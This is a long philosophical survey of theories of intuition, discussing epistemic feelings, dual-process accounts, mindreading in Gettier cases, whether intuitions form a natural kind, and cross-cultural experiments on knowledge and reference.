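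The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another way to distinguish expert intuitions from philosophical ones. Some philosophers think that perception can present much more than colours and shapes. If so, a trained nurse might have a perceptual experience that a baby is ill, just as anyone can have one of something red. Her intuition would then be a perception, like seeing that it is raining. The same might be true of a chess master looking at a board, but it would not be true of the mother, who has only heard that the police have arrested her son.

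### When something feels wrong

In the late twentieth century the J. Paul Getty Museum in Los Angeles considered buying a large statue of a young man, supposedly from ancient Greece. Experts tested it for a year and declared it authentic. Then a former curator of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York glanced at it and immediately doubted that it was genuine. According to Zander and colleagues, other authorities also felt something was wrong but could not say what. Nobody has established whether the statue is ancient or a modern forgery.

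McGahhey and Van Leeuwen (2018), in *Interpreting Intuitions*, think that people often respond to thought experiments in the same way. They imagine someone reading Gettier's paper in 1963 who firmly believes that knowledge is justified true belief. When this reader tries to apply the word "knowledge" to the belief of Smith, a character in the paper, "something feels very wrong". McGahhey and Van Leeuwen say that this feeling is the intuition. The reader cannot yet tell from the feeling what is wrong. Perhaps Smith does not know, or perhaps he was never justified.

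On their account, the reader's imagination passes the story to an unconscious system that holds information about knowledge, and the system produces an error signal. They compare this with grammar. A teacher might say that nouns are plural only when they refer to more than one thing. The phrase "0.5 piece of cake" obeys that rule but still sounds wrong, and a speaker can notice this without having any idea which rule it breaks. The reader then has to interpret the signal, roughly as follows:

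1. The story made me feel that something was wrong.
2. If Smith is justified, and justified true belief is knowledge, the story should not have felt wrong.
3. So at least one of those claims is false.
4. Given everything else I believe, the definition of knowledge is the one to give up.

Another reader with different beliefs might have the same feeling and decide that Smith was not justified. So on this view, "Smith does not know" is a judgment that the reader reaches by interpretation.

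The main evidence for the account is that people say very different things about what is apparently the same reaction. In surveys, people from several countries tend to deny that characters like Smith have knowledge. But Simon Cullen found that people are more willing to say such a character "knows" when the alternative is "doesn't know" than when it is "only believes". Another study found that people who score lower on empathy tests are less likely to say the character is justified. Philosophers such as Williamson and Malmgren also disagree about the exact content of the intuition. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen ask why that content should be hard to work out if the reader is conscious of a definite claim.

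The disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence, because people can believe a claim without agreeing on how to analyse it. Everyone understands "The whale is a mammal", but it takes some thought to say whether it is about each whale, typical whales or a species. The survey results are not decisive either. Someone looking at turquoise may call it blue if the only other choice is red, but not if the other choice is turquoise, even though their experience of the colour is definite and the same both times.

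A reader could also have the feeling *because* of a definite verdict. Someone who has always accepted a definition that implies Smith knows will naturally feel that something is wrong when it strikes them that he doesn't. A student with no theory of knowledge might also find that Smith doesn't know, but feel no alarm. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen could reply that even the student first feels some resistance to the word "knows". But a feeling that "knows" is the wrong word for Smith is already very close to the claim that he doesn't know.

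McGahhey and Van Leeuwen also argue from fiction. People agree that there is something right about the sentence "Hermione can cast spells", but some call it true, while others say it cannot be true because Hermione does not exist. Smith does not exist either, so McGahhey and Van Leeuwen think it unclear what proposition about him a reader could be conscious of. But by the same reasoning, it would also be unclear what the reader judges after interpreting the feeling, and they say that this judgment has a definite content.

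They claim only that many reactions to thought experiments are like this, and they set mathematical intuitions aside. This is sensible, since Bealer is drawn to a specific claim about sets, not left with a vague sense that something about them is right. The account fits the mother better. She may first feel that something is wrong with what the police have told her, and only then conclude that her son is innocent. The same feeling could have led her to conclude instead that they had arrested somebody else.

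### Feelings about one's own thinking

The feeling that a name is on the tip of your tongue is what psychologists call an epistemic feeling, meaning a feeling about your own thinking. Other epistemic feelings include the feeling that you have forgotten something, that you have made an error, or that an answer is right.

Paget-Woods (2020), in *A New Theory of Intuition*, argues that the intuitions philosophers rely on are epistemic feelings, which the mind produces as it monitors its own processes, in response to features such as how fluently they run. Like Bealer, he thinks intuitions are intellectual seemings and not beliefs or dispositions to believe. But he denies that they are sui generis, because psychologists already recognise epistemic feelings. Loev (2022), in *Affectivism about intuitions*, also classes intuitions as epistemic feelings, and adds that they are mild emotions.

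Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook ran the best-known experiments on the feeling of rightness, reported in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011). They used the two-response method. A participant reads a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind, and rates how right it feels. The participant can then think about the same problem for as long as they like before giving a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The experimenters record both answers, the rating, and the time spent on each answer.

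Thompson and colleagues gave different problems to four groups. Two groups, of 60 and 48 people, judged inferences from "if" sentences. A third, of 128, estimated probabilities in problems where a description of a person might lead them to ignore how common such people are. The fourth, of 64, judged whether conclusions followed from pairs of general statements. In all four groups, people spent longer rethinking first answers that felt less right and were more likely to change them. Faster first answers also felt more right.

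The feeling of rightness seems to work as a signal of whether to stop thinking. The experiments do not quite establish this, because a hard problem might cause a slow answer, a weak feeling and a long rethink without the feeling causing the rethink.

If intuitions are feelings of this kind, Bealer's condition is easier to understand. The comprehension principle is short and simple, and examples such as the set of teacups come readily to mind. Russell's proof gives a good reason to reject the principle but does not make it harder to think about, so the principle may still feel right. This would also bring hunches and intuitions closer together. Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack have found evidence that sets of words with a common link are slightly easier to process, that this produces a faint pleasant feeling, and that people rely on the feeling when they judge that the words belong together.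 The same kind of feeling could accompany both a good guess about SALT, DEEP and FOAM and the verdict on Smith, and the two might then differ mainly in strength.

The reader's sense that something is very wrong with calling Smith's belief "knowledge" also sounds like a feeling of error. If so, McGahhey and Van Leeuwen would be describing the same state as Paget-Woods. They would disagree about whether the state has definite content, because Paget-Woods treats an intuition as evidence for its content, which requires it to have some.

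But a feeling of rightness does not seem to be enough for an intuition. In Bengson's example, someone who has memorised a square root may give it instantly and feel certain of it, yet have no impression that it is so. Someone who looks out of the window and says that it is raining probably feels just as certain. Paget-Woods can exclude the rain case because he is talking about intellectual feelings, but memorised arithmetic is harder to exclude on that ground. A defender of his view might say that being sure of one's memory is a different feeling from a claim's seeming right in itself. That is plausible, but the second feeling then needs describing, and Thompson and colleagues' rating scale does not separate the two.

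It is also unclear whether the feeling is the intuition or only goes with it. In the two-response method, people give an answer and then rate how right it feels. If Gettier's readers are similar, "Smith doesn't know" comes to mind first and then feels right to them. Williamson could call the answer a judgment and the feeling a sign of the person's confidence in it. Paget-Woods's proposal is a real alternative only if the feeling is what makes the claim seem true.

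He suggests that philosophers should treat intuitions as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one's thinking is going. A feeling that Smith doesn't know would then be like a gauge on a machine, from which an engineer learns about the machine directly and about its products only indirectly. Like a gauge, such a feeling can be faulty. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to think a statement true when it appears in a clearer typeface, because it is easier to read. With a word problem, researchers can compare how right an answer feels with whether it is right, to find out how far to trust the feeling. They couldn't test the feeling about Smith this way without first knowing whether he knows.

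## Are intuitions the output of fast, automatic thinking?

If a feeling of rightness is a sign of how one's thinking went, perhaps the thinking is what makes something an intuition. Many psychologists use the word this way, calling a judgment intuitive because the person arrived at it automatically and without effort.

The standard example is a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

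### Two types of thinking

Dual-process theories explain the two answers by distinguishing two types of thinking. There are many such theories, and Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend theirs by claiming less than the popular version does. They used to speak of System 1 and System 2 but gave up these labels, partly because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, when it covers a great variety of them. They now speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and they separate the features that define each type from those that usually go with it:

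| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; makes little demand on working memory | Needs working memory; keeps suppositions apart from beliefs |
| Typical features | Fast, unconscious, associative, biased | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct |

Working memory holds the few things a person can consciously keep in mind at once. A process is autonomous if it runs whenever something triggers it, without the person directing it. On this theory, Type 1 processing supplies 10 cents as a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes. But Evans and Stanovich stress that quick thinking is often right and that slow reasoning can lead to a wrong answer.

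Some of Evans and Stanovich's evidence comes from experiments on logic. In one set, 71% of people accepted an argument concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes, while only 10% accepted one concluding that some millionaires are not rich people. The arguments have the same form, and both are invalid, so people were apparently judging the conclusions by how believable they were. When people have to hurry, or to remember something else at the same time, they rely more on believability and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich say that if these conditions merely made the task harder, we should expect more random errors, but instead one way of answering weakens and another takes over.

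Evans and Stanovich's definition makes it hard to say that responses to thought experiments are simply Type 1, because they count running thought experiments among the things Type 2 processing makes possible. Readers of Gettier's example have to remember what Smith believes, where he is wrong and whose pockets contain coins, while knowing that none of it happened. But reaching the verdict may involve a different type of processing from following the story.

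### Recognising knowledge

Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, thinks intuitions are the output of fast, automatic thinking. It takes effort to keep searching a crowd for a friend, but none to recognise the friend's face. She thinks the verdict on Smith comes just as automatically as that recognition.

According to Nagel, this verdict comes from mindreading, psychologists' term for our everyday capacity to tell what other people know, believe and want. We often do this without noticing how. For example, we can tell fear from surprise by tiny differences in the brows and nostrils, though few of us could say what the differences are. She argues that we usually recognise knowledge in the same way, without consulting a theory of knowledge. Even Alvin Goldman, who proposed that knowledge requires the right sort of causal connection to the facts, later judged some new cases in ways that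 conflicted with his theory. We also get a lot of practice at mindreading, since "know" and "think" are the eighth and twelfth most common verbs in English.

*The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions* (Boyd and Nagel 2013) uses an example from the fourteenth-century philosopher Peter of Mantua. You see Plato run past, mistake him for Socrates and conclude that Socrates is running. Socrates does happen to be running, but in a distant city. Peter expected his readers to agree that you don't know that Socrates is running, and used the case against the theory that knowledge is confident true belief. If mindreading does not depend on people's theories, we can understand how a reader who held that theory could still feel that you don't know.

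On Nagel's account, the mother is also more like Gettier's readers, because she uses the same capacity to work out what her son would or wouldn't want to do.

### Why some verdicts feel strong

Nagel explains the force of intuitions with a model by the psychologist Asher Koriat. In a 1976 study, Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages with their translations. 94% correctly guessed that the Chinese words *ching* and *chung* meant "light" and "heavy" in that order, but only 18% correctly guessed that the Hindi words *ranjida* and *khush* meant "sad" and "happy". People were more confident when they gave the popular answer, whether or not it was right. On the pairs that most people got wrong, less confident answers were right 34% of the time and more confident answers only 24%.

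Koriat's explanation is that when we answer such a question, our minds draw a sample from a large pool of relevant considerations. We give the answer that most of the sample favours, and we feel more confident the more one-sided the sample is. Suppose that three-quarters of the pool favours one answer and that the sample contains seven considerations. The chance that at least six of them favour that answer is

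0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25 ≈ 0.445,

while the chance that at least six favour the other answer is only about 0.001. So someone who feels sure has probably given the answer that they would give again, and that other people with a similar pool would give too.

If this model applies to judgments about knowledge, it explains how Gettier could expect philosophers to share his verdict although most of them had accepted the definition it refuted. It might also explain Koksvik's observation that two equally clear intuitions can differ in strength, since the sample behind one might be more one-sided than the sample behind the other. But on this model, an intuition's strength is a sign of agreement and only indirectly, if at all, a sign of truth. Nagel cites one study of stories about knowledge whose results fit the model. Stephen Stich, a critic of the use of intuitions in epistemology, is far from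 convinced that the model extends to philosophical questions.

### The stopped clock

Mindreading might also explain why people's verdicts about knowledge form a paradoxical pattern. Nagel, in *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases*, describes a study that she ran with colleagues on 222 Canadian students. In one story, Wanda is out for a walk, glances at a station clock and sees that it says 4:15, which is the right time. There were three versions of this story, and each student read only one. The same was true of seven other stories. The table gives the percentage of students who said that the character knew, leaving out those who had misunderstood the facts:

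| Version | Wanda | Average of all eight stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 72.0% |
| The clock works, but she couldn't have told if it had stopped | 42% | 39.8% |
| The clock stopped two days ago and happens to be right | 44% | 32.9% |

The third version is a Gettier case. The verdict on the second is a problem because the clock works, and reminding the reader that clocks can stop doesn't change Wanda's situation. She is no worse off than in the first version, where most students said that she knew. But anyone who dismisses the verdict on the second version as an illusion needs a reason not to dismiss the verdict on the third, which is about equally popular.

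Nagel thinks the second and third verdicts have the same cause. In mindreading, we rely on the evidence a person has and cannot detect how they are thinking about it. Both versions of the story make the reader think about evidence Wanda didn't collect, such as whether the clock's hands were moving. The reader is then thinking about the time more carefully than Wanda is, and by that standard a glance is not enough.

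Nagel had earlier suggested that in cases like the second, readers mistakenly see the character as thinking as carefully as they do. But if readers made this mistake in the third version too, the Gettier verdict would also rest on an error. She now suggests that readers use their own way of thinking only as a benchmark, which suits the Gettier case but not the second. One reason might be that a more careful Wanda would have discovered a real fault in the third version but found nothing wrong in the second.

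This explains well why the verdicts are similar, and the explanation depends on what mindreading in particular can and can't do. Calling the verdicts "automatic" would not have predicted the similarity. But a sceptic, who thinks we know very little, could reply that the careful benchmark is the right one in all three versions. The psychology explains how readers come to judge Wanda, but we still need a view about knowledge to say when they are right.

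### Does everyone read minds alike?

In a 2001 paper, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stich reported that people from different cultural backgrounds gave different verdicts on a Gettier case. Nagel replied that people in all cultures share a capacity for mindreading. In *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, Stich (2011) argues that her reply depends on two claims, that mindreading produces our verdicts about knowledge and that it is universal. He says that "mindreading" has several meanings, and that the psychological evidence doesn't support both claims under any one of them. He adds that Koriat's model predicts agreement only among people whose pools of considerations are similar, and that culture may affect those pools.

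Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, answers that she never denied that intuitions vary. Eyesight varies too, and we still rely on it. If everyone were right 95% of the time and erred at random, each of us should expect about one person in twenty to disagree with us about any given case. She thinks disagreement would make intuitions worthless as evidence only if other people were at least as likely to disagree with us as to agree.

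She then counts the results in the 2001 paper. In seven of its eleven comparisons, the majorities of both groups agreed. In two more, one group was evenly split. The majorities disagreed only in the remaining two, which both concerned the same Gettier story about American cars. Later studies did not find this disagreement. In one, by Kim and Yuan, 85.4% of East Asian and 86.2% of Western participants denied that the character had knowledge.

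This is a good defence of using the verdicts as evidence, but it only partly answers Stich's objection, which also concerned where the verdicts come from. People could agree about Smith for different reasons. Nagel points out that every language in a large database covering all inhabited continents has words for "know" and "think". This suggests that people everywhere distinguish knowledge from mere belief, though they could do so and still disagree about stopped-clock cases.

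De Cruz raises another doubt in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*. A capacity can be useful without being accurate. Children learn mostly from well-meaning adults, so they may benefit from crediting others with knowledge too readily, while someone surrounded by liars may do better by being too strict. So even if everyone has the same capacity for recognising knowledge, it might be biased towards crediting or denying knowledge, depending on what it is for.

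### Too wide and too narrow

Nagel's account is about one family of intuitions. The simpler claim, that an intuition is whatever Type 1 processing produces, has to cover all intuitions, but it also covers much that isn't an intuition. Recognising a face is a Type 1 process, and so is remembering that 5³ is 125 once a pupil has learned it by heart. On this claim, someone who looks out of the window and judges that it is raining would also have an intuition, because seeing that it is raining needs no deliberate control and little working memory.

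On this view, hunches would also count as intuitions. In experiments that Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, people studied strings of letters that followed complicated rules and then sorted new strings by whether they seemed to fit. They did much better than chance, though they could say almost nothing about the rules, and people told to reason about the rules did worse. Philosophers would not use the sense that a string fits to support a theory. Stich accepts that philosophers' verdicts about cases are all intuitive in Nagel's sense, but says many philosophers would deny that every judgment that is intuitive in this sense is a philosophical intuition.

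If we excluded perception, memory and hunches by name, those exclusions would be what distinguishes intuitions from them, and "Type 1" would describe only what they all share.

The claim may also be too narrow, since some intuitions come only after long thought. Bealer's students had to reflect before they saw that the sentence about the number of planets had two readings. But slowness alone does not rule out Type 1 processing. Nagel (2014), in *Intuition, reflection, and the command of knowledge*, says that such processing can be slow when it has a lot of information to combine. She distinguishes it from reflective thinking by how it uses working memory, and illustrates the difference with two anagrams. Most readers automatically see "involuntary" in "involnutray". With "uersoippv" (purposive), they have to try arrangements one after another, and each attempt guides the next. Nagel calls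 this second kind of thinking reflective and says that it reaches an attitude through a progression of conscious thoughts.

By this standard, Chudnoff's example of the circles looks reflective, since the person reaches the conclusion by going through a series of images. Yet many philosophers would call it a clear example of an intuition. Nagel could reply that the images only supply the material, as the passing faces do for someone searching a crowd, and that the conclusion comes automatically.

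That reply is plausible, but it makes the first problem worse. Nagel agrees with John Locke that each step in a piece of reasoning is intuitive. When someone trying to solve the anagram considers "pupersoiv", it strikes them at once that this is not a word. If an automatic last step is enough to make a conclusion an intuition, then the last line of a long division is one too. To avoid this, a defender has to say that the earlier steps of the division support the answer, while the images of the circles only prompt the conclusion. This distinction, between having reasons and not having them, does not seem to match the one between Type 2 and Type 1 thinking.

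### Intuitions that take practice

De Cruz accepts that intuitions come from Type 1 processing and uses a distinction from Robert McCauley to sort them by how people acquire them. McCauley calls abilities maturationally natural if they develop in early childhood without much teaching, such as speaking a language or telling what someone wants. Other abilities, such as reading or playing the guitar, become just as effortless, but only after long practice. A native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical is of the first kind, and a mathematician's sense that a theorem is provable is of the second.

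De Cruz thinks that most verdicts about cases come from abilities that develop naturally. But a Hume scholar may sense how Hume would have answered an objection without remembering any passage that settles it, and that takes training. In her view, philosophers are especially good at inventing stories that bring out natural intuitions at the right point in an argument. Training doesn't seem to protect their own quick responses from error. Byrd (2014), in *Intuitive and Reflective Responses in Philosophy*, found that people with philosophical training did better on a test with questions like the bat-and-ball problem, but still made some of the usual mistakes.

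Natural intuitions can survive a great deal of learning. Young children tend to explain things by their purposes, and may say that mountains are there for climbing. De Cruz reports that physical scientists at leading American universities were more likely to accept claims like "mosses form around rocks to stop soil erosion" when they had to answer quickly. If set theorists were also more likely to accept the comprehension principle when they had to answer quickly, that would suggest an automatic process that Russell's proof had not changed.

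It is hard to say which kind of intuition the principle produces. Children sort things into groups without much teaching, but understanding a claim about every possible condition takes some education. Perhaps the principle appeals to beginners because of their natural ability to sort, and a logician to whom it no longer appeals has acquired a practised response that replaces the original one.

### Are there two types at all?

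Some psychologists think dual-process theory is mistaken. If they are right, it is a poor basis for defining intuitions. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features could combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If there were only two types of thinking, each with a fixed set of features, only two of the 64 combinations would occur.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised a similar objection in a 2018 article that called the division into two types a myth. They considered whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient, and argued that there is no good evidence that these four features vary together. A touch typist, for instance, intends to type each word but finds the letters with hardly any effort.

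Evans and Stanovich had already answered the general objection. They agree that the features often occur without one another, and say that the two types need only one feature that always distinguishes them. This is fair, but it removes much of the content of the claim about intuitions. If "Type 1" means only that a process runs by itself with little use of working memory, then calling an intuition a Type 1 output does not imply that it is fast, unconscious or prone to error.

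The verdict on Smith may not pass even this reduced test. Nagel mentions evidence that working out other people's mental states sometimes draws on the resources that Type 2 thinking uses, though psychologists disagree about how to interpret it. Researchers could test this by letting people finish reading a Gettier case and then having half of them keep a string of digits in mind while they decide whether Smith knows. If remembering the digits changed their verdicts, the verdicts would depend on working memory.

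Bence Bago and Wim De Neys ran this sort of test on the bat-and-ball problem in seven studies, published in 2019. They used the two-response method, but people had to give their first answer against a deadline and while remembering something else, which left little chance to deliberate. Many who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had already given it as their first answer, so they had not corrected a tempting wrong one. If they used the extra time for anything, it may have been to check their answer.

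These results count against the idea that the correct answer has to come from Type 2 processing. In 2023 De Neys went further and argued that there is no solid evidence that any kind of answer requires Type 2 processing. He still holds that people deliberate, and he proposed a new dual-process model. But if he is right, nobody can tell from an answer alone which type of processing produced it.

### Can a process define a state?

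Intuitions might be ordinary judgments that count as intuitions because a particular sort of process produced them. Sunburn is also defined by its cause. A burn from a hot pan may look exactly like sunburn, but it isn't sunburn, because the sun did not cause it. This account of intuitions fits Nagel's view that intuition and reflection differ in their processing, not in what it produces. Intuition would then be a distinct process and not a distinct state.

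This proposal is compatible with most accounts of what an intuition is. An autonomous process runs when something triggers it, whatever else the person knows. That is a good explanation of why the comprehension principle still appeals to Bealer, but it leaves open whether the process gives him an inclination to believe the principle or a seeming that it is true.

Learning that a judgment came from Type 1 processing also tells us little about it. The person will probably find it hard to say how they reached it, and distracting them would probably have made little difference, but we can't tell whether the judgment is likely to be true. We learn more from finding out which process produced it. For example, if we know that mindreading ignores how other people are thinking, we have reason to be careful with stories that mention possibilities the character has not considered.

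Nagel herself gives a case where the type of processing is not enough. A philosopher who has spent years applying one theory of knowledge may come to see its verdicts immediately, without reasoning through the theory. These verdicts are as automatic as the one that surprised Gettier's readers, but they don't independently support the theory, because they came from it.

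## Do intuitions form one kind or several?

Nagel attributes intuitions about knowledge to mindreading, but mindreading cannot explain why the comprehension principle appeals to people, since sets have no minds. If quite different processes produce these two intuitions, we may learn nothing about one from a discovery about the other. "Intuition" might then be a name for several kinds of state, or for no kind in particular.

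### What makes a kind natural

Gold is a natural kind because findings about some samples, such as their melting point, carry over to the rest. They carry over because every gold atom has 79 protons, and that number largely determines how gold behaves. Living things of the same kind vary more. The philosopher of science Richard Boyd suggested that members of a kind may share only a cluster of features, which tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Most tigers have stripes because they inherit similar genes, but a tiger without stripes is still a tiger.

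Jade, which may be either jadeite or nephrite, is not a natural kind. Suppose a geologist measures the hardness of a thousand pieces of jade, and all of them happen to be jadeite. She has learned how hard jadeite is but nothing about nephrite, which is softer. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this kind of example to argue that there are no scientific laws about jade as such.

Psychologists found that memory is a bit like jade, in that one name covers more than one kind of thing. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. So a person's memory for events can fail while their memory for skills works well, and testing only one of them doesn't justify conclusions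 about memory in general.

People who attack or defend appeals to intuition usually want to generalise about its reliability, meaning how often it gives true answers. To do that, they need to know whether intuition is one kind of thing, like gold, or several, like memory.

### Different processes

Nado (2014), in *Why Intuition?*, thinks it is more like memory. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

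1. Several fundamentally different mental processes produce the states that philosophers call intuitions.
2. Evidence that one process is reliable, or unreliable, may tell us next to nothing about a fundamentally different one.
3. So it is a mistake to ask whether intuition is reliable, and philosophers should ask about much narrower categories.

There is a good deal of evidence that people think about different subjects in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, people use distinct sets of concepts and knowledge to think about objects, minds, numbers and morality.

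People often make the same mistake about how objects move. A ball that shoots out of a curved tube lying flat on a table rolls away in a straight line, but the psychologist Michael McCloskey found that many adults expect it to keep curving. They seem to think, as medieval scientists did, that a moving object carries an inner force that gradually runs out. Some make this mistake even after studying physics at university.

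People have a rough sense of quantity that does not depend on exact arithmetic. The Mundurukú, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers above about five. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues reported that Mundurukú adults could compare large groups of dots about as well as French adults, but did much worse on arithmetic that required an exact answer.

People can also be worse at mindreading than their other abilities would predict. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne then moves it to a box. They asked children where Sally would look for the marble. Of 20 autistic children, 16 pointed to the box. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 correctly pointed to the basket, although their average mental age was lower than the autistic children's. Psychologists still disagree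 about what this shows about autism, but it suggests that mindreading is not just general intelligence applied to people.

Intuitions about a single subject, such as morality, may also come from more than one process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Areas linked to emotion were more active in cases like the footbridge than in cases where people tend to favour the best overall result. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the same part of the brain as Bechara's card players. The patients were unusually likely to approve of directly killing one person to save others, but gave ordinary answers to less emotional dilemmas. Something similar may be true of logic, since Vinod Goel and colleagues found that people use partly different brain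 areas to judge an argument about familiar things and an argument of the same form about letters.

Together these findings make it very likely that no single mechanism produces everything people call an intuition. They don't show how many kinds there are, because processes that differ in mechanism can still be of one kind. Recognising a face and reading a word use partly different brain areas, but both are seeing. A process also belongs to many types at once. The process behind the verdict on Smith is mindreading, but it is also mindreading about a fictional person and mindreading from a written description, and some of these types may be more reliable than others. Nado therefore needs some way of deciding which differences are fundamental. Andow reports in *Thin, Fine and with Sensitivity* that Nado allows that one could divide intuitions by subject, such as moral or epistemological, but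 suspects that the truth is more complicated.

Dividing intuitions by process would also group the test cases differently. If Nagel is right, the mother's sense that her son is innocent would belong with the verdict on Smith, and Bealer's attraction to the comprehension principle would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead groups the verdict on Smith with Bealer's attraction and leaves out the mother's sense, though it acknowledges Nado's doubts.

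Defining intuitions as the products of fast, automatic thinking does no better at picking out a single kind. Chudnoff (2019), in *In Search of Intuition*, says that the fast processes outside perception are probably an assortment with only superficial properties in common. He adds that Evans and Stanovich's criterion, autonomy, is defined negatively. Invertebrates are also defined negatively, as animals without a backbone, so the category includes both octopuses and beetles, and knowing how an octopus breathes doesn't help explain how a beetle does.

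### Where should the divisions go?

Andow agrees with Nado that philosophers should not assess all intuitions together, but he doubts that dividing them by the process that produced them would help anyone do philosophy better. If an evil demon caused 5% of our intuitions and the other 95% were highly reliable, learning not to trust the demon's intuitions would be almost useless unless we could tell which ones they were. Since people usually can't tell which process produced an intuition, Andow recommends dividing intuitions by things philosophers can notice, such as the subject, the wording of the case, or how long they thought about it. At Nagel's suggestion, he also considers cheap devices that could extend the list, such as a blood sugar monitor if intuitions got worse when blood sugar was low.

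This is sensible advice about method, which is all Andow intends it to be. Someone sorting mushrooms to eat may have to go by colour and smell, but the species determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. Similarly, the noticeable features of an intuition are a good guide to its reliability only if they vary with what produced it or with how hard the question is. Andow's approach therefore complements Nado's.

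In *Carving Intuition at its Joints*, Schukraft (2016) calls intuition "a gerrymandered and disjunctive kind", meaning that its boundaries are artificial and its members have nothing in common except that each fits one item or another on a list. In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Schukraft argues that anyone who criticises intuitions must either challenge all of them, and rely on some intuition in doing so, or challenge only some and explain what is wrong with those and not with the rest.

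To avoid the dilemma, Schukraft recommends that philosophers who study philosophical method stop talking about intuition and ask about narrower categories. There are three ways to draw them:

- By psychological origin, as Nado suggests.
- By the context in which people use them. A detective and a philosopher might both judge that someone doesn't know something, one to solve a crime and the other to refute a theory.
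- By how exotic their content is. Gettier's job applicants could exist in any town, but Putnam's Twin Earth could not.

These divisions cut across each other, and only the division by origin looks much like a division into natural kinds. Exoticism comes in degrees, as height does, so it does not sort intuitions into distinct kinds. Sorting by exoticism may still be useful, because a process that works well on everyday cases might get steadily worse as the cases become stranger.

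Schukraft thinks that narrower categories would change several arguments about intuition, including one about calibration, which means checking a source of evidence against an independent one. Robert Cummins, who pressed this argument against intuition, compared intuition with Galileo's telescope. Galileo could point the telescope at distant buildings and then walk over to check what he had seen, which gave him a reason to trust it when he pointed it at the moon. If intuition is one instrument, we can check our intuitions about simple sums by counting and then have some confidence in our intuitions about knowledge. If it is several, checking the sums gives us no reason to trust our intuitions about knowledge, but it would also be wrong to distrust them because the comprehension principle turned out to be false.

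### Knowledge and names

Some experimental philosophers, who run experiments on how people respond to philosophical cases, drew conclusions about intuitions in general from a few kinds of case. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, for example, wrote in 2007 that the evidence seemed to show "the unsuitability of intuitions to serve as evidence at all" (quoted in Cumby 2015, *Concepts, Cases, and Compellingness*). That conclusion is reasonable only if intuitions are similar enough that findings about some apply to the others. Two sets of experiments show that generalizing in this way is risky.

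In a 2001 study, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave American students a story about Bob and his friend Jill. Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

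The other began with a 2004 paper by Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich, and used an example of Kripke's. John has heard only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem, the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript and took the credit. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it? If a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description, John is talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it clear that John is talking about Gödel, and most philosophers of language agree.

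The table shows how many people agreed with most philosophers, who say that Bob only believes and that John is talking about Gödel. The 2004 figures are averages over two similar stories.

| Story | Participants | Gave the usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jill's car (2001) | 66 Western students | 74% |
| Jill's car (2001) | 23 East Asian students | 43% |
| Jill's car (2001) | 23 students from Indian subcontinental backgrounds | 39% |
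| Gödel (2004) | 31 Western students | 57% |
| Gödel (2004) | 41 Chinese students | 32% |

The two results look alike, but later research treated them very differently. The groups in the 2001 study were small. Ten of the 23 East Asian students gave the usual verdict, and the 95% margin of error on such a figure is about

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 23) ≈ 0.20,

so the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 23% to 63%. When Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the study, he did not find the difference, and neither did Kim and Yuan.

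In 2011 Stich was still defending the idea that verdicts about knowledge might vary between cultures. But in 2017 he, Machery and others reported on people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In all four countries, people judged that a character could have a justified true belief without knowledge, and the researchers suggested that a shared and perhaps innate understanding of knowledge might be responsible. Another 2017 paper extended the research to 24 sites and 17 languages, and again the verdict was widespread. Boyd and Nagel point out that even critics of these intuitions had granted that there might be a "common core" of reliable ones. For example, hardly anyone thinks that a person knows something false, however good their evidence.

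The cultural difference over names has held up much better. In 2021, Noah van Dongen and colleagues combined the studies that had repeated the Gödel experiment and concluded that the difference was real. Even among Westerners, only a little over half agreed with Kripke in 2004.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people interpret the question differently. "Who is John talking about?" could mean whom John has in mind or whom he is actually talking about, given a theft he has never heard of. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood reported in 2011 that about two-fifths of their American participants chose Gödel when they read the original question, but nearly three-quarters did when the wording made clear that it was about the facts and not John's point of view. The ambiguity explains some of the variation among Westerners, but cultures could still differ even with clearer wording.

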